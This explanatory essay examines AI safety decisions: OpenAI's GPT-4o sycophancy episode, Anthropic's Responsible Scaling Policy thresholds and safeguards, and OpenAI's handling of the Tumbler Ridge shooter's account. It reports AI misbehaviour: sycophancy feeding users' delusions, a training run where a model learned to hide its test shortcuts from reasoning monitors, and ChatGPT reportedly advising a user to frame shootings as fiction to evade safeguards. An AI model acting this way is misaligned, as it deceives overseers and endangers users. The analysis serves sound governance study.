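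The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. HH can't account for these cases, because it was in use for only a few days and they stretch across the spring and summer. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his life in April. His parents have sued OpenAI. News reports can't show how many of these crises would have happened without a chatbot.

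Ordinary use may not quickly expose a harmful fault. A person whom ChatGPT has convinced of a grand discovery is unlikely to press thumbs-down. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

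Scale makes the problem worse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. Suppose an update pushes one user in 100,000 into a crisis. A trial with 10,000 people has a 90% chance of including no such case, while a full release would harm 5,000 people. Releasing an update and watching for problems is a reasonable way to find common, mild faults, but it reveals rare, serious ones only after people have been harmed.

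### New rules and later releases

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

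The promised tests appeared in August, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company graded answers to a fixed set of realistic prompts, giving lower scores for less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. OpenAI also changed its user trials, which had misled it in April. It graded a random sample of the model's answers instead of relying on whether people liked them, and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

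The card's section on sycophancy doesn't give a score that would have stopped the release, so the test may still have been a formality. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

It is harder to tell from later system cards whether OpenAI still tests for sycophancy. The health and alignment chapters of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for mental health conversations and for deceiving users, but none for sycophancy. The company may still run the test and either report it elsewhere or not publish it. The clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block a launch is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, reportedly over deceptive behaviour (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels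 GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

User approval still influenced OpenAI's decisions. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a familiar personality, and OpenAI quickly restored the old model for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). That October, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and announced a "Code Orange". The memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

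The new sycophancy score has its own weakness, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term. But it warns that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. Unless the graders can recognise subtle flattery, the falling score is as consistent with better-hidden flattery as with a real improvement.

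Google has documented a similar effect with a different fault. Models sometimes take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem, and often say so in the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected this reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved a lot. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts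 about as often as before.

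## Anthropic's thresholds: a precautionary step in 2025, new rules in 2026

Anthropic had written a rule in advance for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, whereas OpenAI had no rule for what to do when testers doubted GPT-4o but its scores looked good. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its rule to Claude Opus 4, releasing the model with stronger safeguards because it could not show that they were unnecessary. Nine months later it replaced much of the rule with a policy that leaves more to judgement.

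### The policy in May 2025

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a stated level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out, grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2, the baseline, included training a model to refuse dangerous requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to run a stolen copy, from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.

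Four capability thresholds determined when Anthropic had to move up a level.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4, with details to follow |
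| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risk from models with harmful goals is acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress, fitting about two years of it into one | At least ASL-4 security, with details to follow |

Anthropic tested models in two stages. In the preliminary assessment, it checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if it performed as though it had been trained with four times the computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up. A model that met either condition needed a full assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order one. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

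For the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to map the most likely routes to catastrophe and test the model for the skills each route required. Its testers had to use versions without safety training, because that training may make a model refuse tasks it is able to do. They also had to have the tools a realistic attacker would have. The company then had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

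If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the policy's rule-out standard required it to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need ASL-4.

Staff presented the evidence in a Capability Report. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case was strong enough, whether the safeguards met ASL-3 and whether to release the model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the board. Neither the board nor the Trust had a vote on the release. Employees could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a route to the board for complaints about the officer.

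If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject. If no substitute was good enough, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of equally capable models until it met the security standard.

These were strong commitments, but a footnote allowed an exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The board could also change the policy after consulting the trust.

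### Why Anthropic could not clear Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans from the group with only internet access scored 25% on average, and plans from the group that also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, each give or take 13 percentage points. Opus 4 multiplied the average score by about 2.5. Anthropic estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, while an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

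The central estimate put Opus 4 just inside the acceptable range. But if the true averages were 20% and 70%, both well within the margins of error, the improvement would be 3.5-fold. The trial also measured written plans, and a good plan is far from a working weapon. Anthropic could reasonably read the result as neither safe nor clearly dangerous.

Other evidence made Anthropic more cautious. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Anthropic treated these impressions as a reason for caution, because an unexplained doubt made it harder to clear the model. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had given good scores more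 weight than testers' impressions.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day as Opus 4, improved less in the tests and did not come close to the threshold, so Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. The different safeguards for the two models suggest that Anthropic used the test results as evidence.

But Anthropic had largely made its decision about Opus 4 beforehand, in response to results from the previous model, Sonnet 3.7. That model had improved somewhat on the weapons-related tasks but remained below the threshold. After releasing it, the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not established that the model needed them.

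### What Anthropic switched on, and what it cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that scan users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic wanted them to stop long, repeated help with a weapons project, since a single fact that anyone can look up adds little danger.

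Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's defences. It paid outsiders to find them, hired firms to watch for them on public forums and black markets, and ran slower checks on conversations afterwards. It planned to respond to any it found by generating many similar attacks and retraining the classifiers on them within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate reasons for biological research could apply for exemptions.

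Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Some required two people to authorise access. Another limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, stealing them at that speed would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

Preparing all this early made caution easier. Anthropic had already run a bounty programme in which outsiders attacked the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. By the time Opus 4 was ready, the drawbacks of caution were some extra computing, which Anthropic called moderate, and some wrongly blocked questions. If the company had started only after seeing the test results, it would have had to hold back a finished model until the work was done, or argue that the model was safe without it. In the decision rule p > C/(eL), early preparation reduces C, so a smaller chance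 of danger justifies acting.

Anthropic could also reverse the decision, and said it might remove the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. Managers can more easily agree to a precaution they expect to be able to reverse. The Challenger engineers lacked this advantage, among others, when NASA took their advice as a permanent launch rule.

It is harder to judge how much the precaution improved safety. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix. The company itself also judged whether its safeguards met its own standard.

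### Changes shortly before the launch

The journalist Garrison Lovely and others criticised Anthropic for changing its commitments shortly before the launch and for releasing its first ASL-3 model without publicly defining the next safety level.

The policy's changelog records two relevant changes. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded any insider who had standing access to the systems that handle the weights or could request temporary access, which left out the employees best placed to steal a model.

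In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It said that few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly affected the risk. For the AI research threshold, its main concern was a model sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft. The argument about biological danger is plausible if a thief keeps the model, but much weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without the classifiers.

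Anthropic explained the missing safety level by saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It said it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, rather than define each level in turn. In March it had published the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, which described the kind of model that would need ASL-4 safeguards. But it had not specified those safeguards, so outsiders could not tell what Anthropic would have to do if it built such a model.

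Anthropic had relaxed its rules before. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. That may be true, and the three-day delay did no obvious harm, but a company that can amend its own rules can always change a rule to fit its practice.

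### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had worked in some respects. Having to meet ASL-3 before launching new models had pushed the company to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

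The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed one, and had hoped that clear crossings would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish.

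Anthropic faced the same problem with its threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4. Two weeks before the rewrite, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of that doubt, it still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much as it had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without being sure that it was required.

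A company can apply a rule-out standard even when the evidence is ambiguous, by adding safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger. That works as long as it can provide them. Anthropic said that the cost of ASL-3 had been reasonable but that higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been obliged to stop because it could neither rule out a danger nor provide the safeguards.

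Anthropic also argued that stopping alone might do harm, because the least careful developers would then determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It had hoped that governments would solve this problem by regulating all developers, but US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would defeat the policy's purpose.

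### What the new policy requires

Anthropic amended the new policy four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could neither reliably jailbreak the model nor steal it. Its own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and advise policymakers on them. Anthropic aspires to follow the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

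Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report assessing all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, it must describe the dangers, the test results and the safeguards, estimate the risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also state whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards match the industry recommendations. If the company argues that its models add little to a danger that competitors already create, it must explain how it compares with them and what it has done to warn the public. Anthropic can release a new model before the next report is due, but must publish a separate analysis at release if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

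**External review.** An outside organisation must review any report that covers a model past the AI research threshold if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers see an almost complete version and have about 30 days to comment. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements but not confidential details. They can't block a release, and they may finish after Anthropic has made its decision.

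In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals for security and other safeguards. It reports on its progress but can change the goals. One goal was to build an internal method that found more jailbreaks than all its bounty programme's participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

**Conditions for delay.** The policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety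 argument, and Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither commitment applies if competitors are close and one of them has such a model but can't make a strong safety argument.

Anthropic divides decision authority as follows.

| Who | Role under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves relevant development and release decisions, interprets the policy, and receives reports of breaches |
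| Chief executive and officer together | Make the final judgement on each Risk Report and on the plans that follow from it, and propose changes to the policy |
| Board | Sees each Risk Report after approval and approves changes to the policy |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sees each Risk Report after approval, advises on changes to the policy, can order an external review, and approves the choice of reviewers |

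Anthropic now needs explicit approval of the report from both the board and the trust if its case for going ahead depends largely on the risk that competitors already create. Under the 2025 policy, they only had to be informed of a decision. In most other cases, they are now informed of the decision after the two executives have approved the report.

Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2, in April, gave the trust its powers over external review and a right to regular briefings. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but also reduced access to the complete report inside the company. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see it. Anthropic now has to show it to at least 200 employees and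 may give the rest a lightly edited version.

### Judgement or a bright line

Defenders of the new policy say that a fixed threshold suits a danger that people can measure, and that people can't yet measure the most serious AI risks. Anthropic had already moved in this direction in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance because fixed tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. A written argument can combine test scores, experts' impressions and the quality of the safeguards. It also opens the reasoning to criticism, whereas a pass mark may hide how little the test measures.

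Critics reply that the old policy would have bound Anthropic when it most wanted to continue. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the new policy, its executives can weigh the same uncertain evidence and decide that the benefits justify the risk. They must publish their reasons, but no finding requires them to stop unless one of the two conditions about competitors applies.

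Both sides can cite Anthropic's experience with ASL-3. Anthropic had promised safeguards that it knew how to build, and it says the promise made it build them faster. That supports the critics, since public goals that the company can revise may not exert the same pressure. But the old policy never specified ASL-4 and already allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if a competitor behaved recklessly, so the commitment it gave up was weaker than it looked.

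Much of the dispute is about how much harm a developer prevents by pausing alone. In the earlier example, a $20 million delay that halved an expected loss of $2 billion was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 2%. If competitors would cause nine-tenths of the prevented harm anyway, the delay removes only 5% of the loss, and the threshold rises to 20%. Anthropic's argument is therefore coherent, but every developer can make it about every other, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. The argument also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how competitors would behave, and Anthropic profits from continuing. The board and the trust must approve such arguments, which addresses this weakness, though neither is as independent of Anthropic as a regulator would be.

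The threshold for AI research soon tested the new approach. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research makes AI progress twice as fast, with further acceleration likely. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said the signs pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

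According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July. The 0.03 gap between that figure and the threshold is far too small to measure reliably, which supports the defenders' argument that a number alone should not settle the matter. But METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen the private version.

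On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its flotation prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense because the research that speeds up progress happens months before the results appear. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing leaves out which models it had in mind and how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check the forecast. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

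A comparable finding would have required at least ASL-4 security under the 2025 policy, but under the new one it calls for a list of company plans, such as keeping central records of all important AI development and having AI search them for threats. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, which is not on the list. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November, saying it was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Since the policy's commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing, this looks like a voluntary choice, and it shows that a company can be cautious without a rule that compels it. Outsiders still can't tell from the pause what would make Anthropic resume releases, or whether different executives would have made the same choice.

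### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Biological risk became harder to judge during 2026. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training produce a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide, and attacks at least as harmful as the COVID-19 pandemic.

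Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was above CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty".

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment by MCNAIR, noted that the judgement depended heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. The latest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from 28 May. Human testing probably suits CB-2 better, because CB-2 concerns what a model adds to a team of experts. But it is slow, and companies now release new models every few months.

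Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and computer security and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

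This arrangement lowers the stakes of the CB-2 judgement, because the public version already has biological safeguards. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed the threshold, its plan would have required it to extend those safeguards to more uses and to study the most likely routes to an attack, but not to withhold the model. A wrong judgement could still cause harm if the existing filters miss the unfamiliar kinds of research that lead to a new weapon.

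Such tests may also give little warning of a sudden jump in ability, because one model's results are a useful guide to the next only while ability grows gradually. Anthropic was able to prepare for Opus 4 because Sonnet 3.7 had already shown a slight improvement on the relevant tasks.

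## Tumbler Ridge: when OpenAI staff discussed calling the police

Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can do. A company that runs a chatbot also picks up signals about individual users, and a few suggest that someone may be planning to hurt people. In June 2025 OpenAI banned one such user's account but decided not to tell the Canadian police about her. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself.

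### From the flag to the ban

OpenAI has confirmed the outline of what happened, most fully in a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company closed the account but made no referral, because it found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also told AP (2026) that it had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. It contacted the RCMP after the attack.

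Public knowledge of the argument among staff comes from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged senior managers to call the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

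Accounts differ on how many people wanted to call the police and on who decided against it. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a dozen staff debating whether to report and deciding not to, while Mother Jones (2026) attributes the decision to company leaders. The victims' lawyers claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Complaints filed in September attribute the recommendation to OpenAI's whole Intelligence and Investigations team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

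These versions could all be true, since two reviewers may have written a recommendation on behalf of their team and persuaded several others in the wider discussion. But the difference matters for judging the decision, because two dissenters in a group of twelve are a weaker signal than a formal finding by the investigators whose job was to assess the threat.

The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team overruled the investigators. The political strategist Chris Lehane leads that team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. The complaints say that Lehane and Sam Altman, the chief executive, approve decisions about referring safety concerns to the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies the claims, and no court has tested them. If the claims are true, OpenAI let people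 responsible for its reputation make decisions about physical danger.

### What the threshold demanded

OpenAI would refer a user to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. This threshold required evidence of danger before the company would act, unlike Anthropic's rule-out standard for biological weapons. The difference is justified because a mistaken referral sends the police after someone who may have done nothing wrong, while an unneeded filter does little harm.

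The requirement of "serious physical harm to others" was the easiest to satisfy, because a shooting plainly qualifies. It excludes self-harm, for which OpenAI directs people to helplines and emergency services, and threats to property.

"Credible" is harder to judge, because it requires some reason to think that the person intends the violence and could carry it out, and a reviewer has only the text. A novelist, a person with frightening intrusive thoughts and a person rehearsing an attack may all type similar sentences. A fictional setting isn't reassuring either. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised this user to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

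The best evidence that a threat is credible may lie outside the conversation. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The victims' lawyers argue that a referral might have led the police to connect this history with the messages OpenAI had, and to step in.

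"Imminent" harm has to be close, and the attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who was certain that the user was dangerous might still have had to conclude that she fell below the threshold. The requirement suits an emergency in which the police have hours to act, but it works much less well for a plan that develops slowly, because there is the most time to intervene in the early months, before the harm is imminent.

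The threshold required both conditions, so a case that clearly met one but narrowly failed the other was not reported outside the company. O'Leary's letter also used the word "planning", which is narrower than "risk", since a person can be dangerous without having written down a plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI later relaxed its criteria because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, which suggests that reviewers in 2025 were looking for all three.

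A Florida case had all three. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded places she often went, described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre, and said he had bought several guns. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to the local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news story by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said that he owned no guns, so even a detailed plan may include a false claim about having weapons. A threshold based on such cases will tend to miss people who repeatedly write about violence without describing a plan.

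### Why a company would set it high

Users tell a chatbot things they may have told nobody else. If they expect the company to report them to the police readily, some will stop, including people with violent thoughts who might have accepted advice to get help. O'Leary's letter describes the protocol as a balance between acting on threats and protecting the privacy of the vast majority, who use ChatGPT responsibly.

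A wrongful report can also do direct harm. The police may question an innocent person, search their home, or arrive armed at the door of someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI usually can't tell which of these will happen, particularly when the person is in another country.

The volume of conversations about violence is also a problem. People ask ChatGPT about it because of the news, a history essay, a film script or a bad day. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. If such a team lowers its threshold without hiring more people, it has less time for each case and may judge the serious ones worse. Police who receive many weak referrals may also take OpenAI's reports less seriously.

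These reasons support a high threshold in general, but they are weaker in a case like this one, which a dozen employees had already singled out for discussion.

### What happened after the ban

A ban stops the company from helping a dangerous user, but it also stops the company from seeing what that person does next. This is a problem when the company hasn't called the police because the threat isn't imminent, since someone then needs to watch whether it becomes imminent. After June 2025 OpenAI could no longer monitor the account it had closed, and the police didn't know about the account. Leaving it open would have let OpenAI keep watching the user, but she could also have kept using it to plan. Of the three options, only a referral would have passed the case to someone who could keep investigating.

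The user opened a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for catching banned people who return, but that the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. Court documents show that the user created it on the same device as the first, NPR reports. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes a further allegation, that an OpenAI help page told people with deactivated accounts how to register again immediately with a different email address. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

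The public knew nothing for months about what the user had discussed after the ban, until filings released in December gave the victims' version. According to the filings, she asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying her guns between June 2025 and the attack. The filings also quote ChatGPT telling her that, because nobody had contacted her, the ban was almost certainly routine enforcement of the terms of service. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI's silence helped reassure her that the police weren't looking for her.

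OpenAI says that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. It also says that ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The number of refusals is an incomplete measure of the chatbot's conduct without the prompts that ChatGPT answered, but it is an alarming risk signal about the user, because most people probably never trigger hundreds of refusals. If many of these came from the second account, the safeguards were reacting to single messages while nobody acted on the total.

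### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose OpenAI's staff review 10,000 flagged accounts and 5 of the users are dangerous, meaning they will attack someone unless somebody intervenes. Under a strict rule, staff refer only users who describe a target, means and timing. Under a looser rule, they also refer users whose messages show a persistent interest in committing violence. All the figures here are invented.

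| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to the police | 12 | 204 |
| Dangerous users among them | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless users among them | 10 | 200 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 17% | 2% |
| Dangerous users missed | 3 | 1 |

The looser rule correctly leaves 98% of harmless users alone, but about 98% of its referrals are wrong. Harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are dangerous users. Better-trained reviewers can reduce this base rate problem but not remove it. Even the looser rule misses one dangerous user.

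The looser rule catches two more dangerous users than the strict one, but it also refers 190 more harmless users to the police, or 95 for each extra dangerous user caught. The police may not prevent an attack even when OpenAI correctly warns them about it. If they stop one in ten of these attacks, the looser rule leads to 950 extra wrongful referrals for every extra attack prevented.

Whether that is too many depends on what police do after a wrongful referral. If an officer checks a database, finds nothing and closes the file, many people would accept 950 wrongful referrals to prevent a school shooting. But if armed officers visit 950 homes, some of those visits may end in injury or death.

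The case for the looser rule therefore depends on evidence that police can act usefully on an early, vague warning and that they treat the people concerned with care. The case for the strict rule depends on evidence that few dangerous users fall below its threshold, or that early warnings rarely prevent attacks. Judging either rule requires knowing how many reviewed users go on to hurt someone, which is hard for a company to find out. It learns that a referral was a false alarm only if the police report back, and that it missed a dangerous user only if the attack makes the news. Researchers could match a sample of unreferred accounts against later police records, but that would intrude on the privacy of many harmless people.

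OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Outsiders can't tell from the total whether OpenAI's threshold is now too high or too low. They would need at least the number of accounts reviewed, the number referred under the old criteria, and what the police found.

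OpenAI reports cases far more often when it doesn't have to predict what someone will do. It sent 126,597 reports about child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. An image of abuse is usually illegal in itself, so a reviewer can confirm the offence by looking at it, whereas a violent conversation is at most a clue that violence may follow.

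### New criteria and Canadian pressure

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. It promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence.

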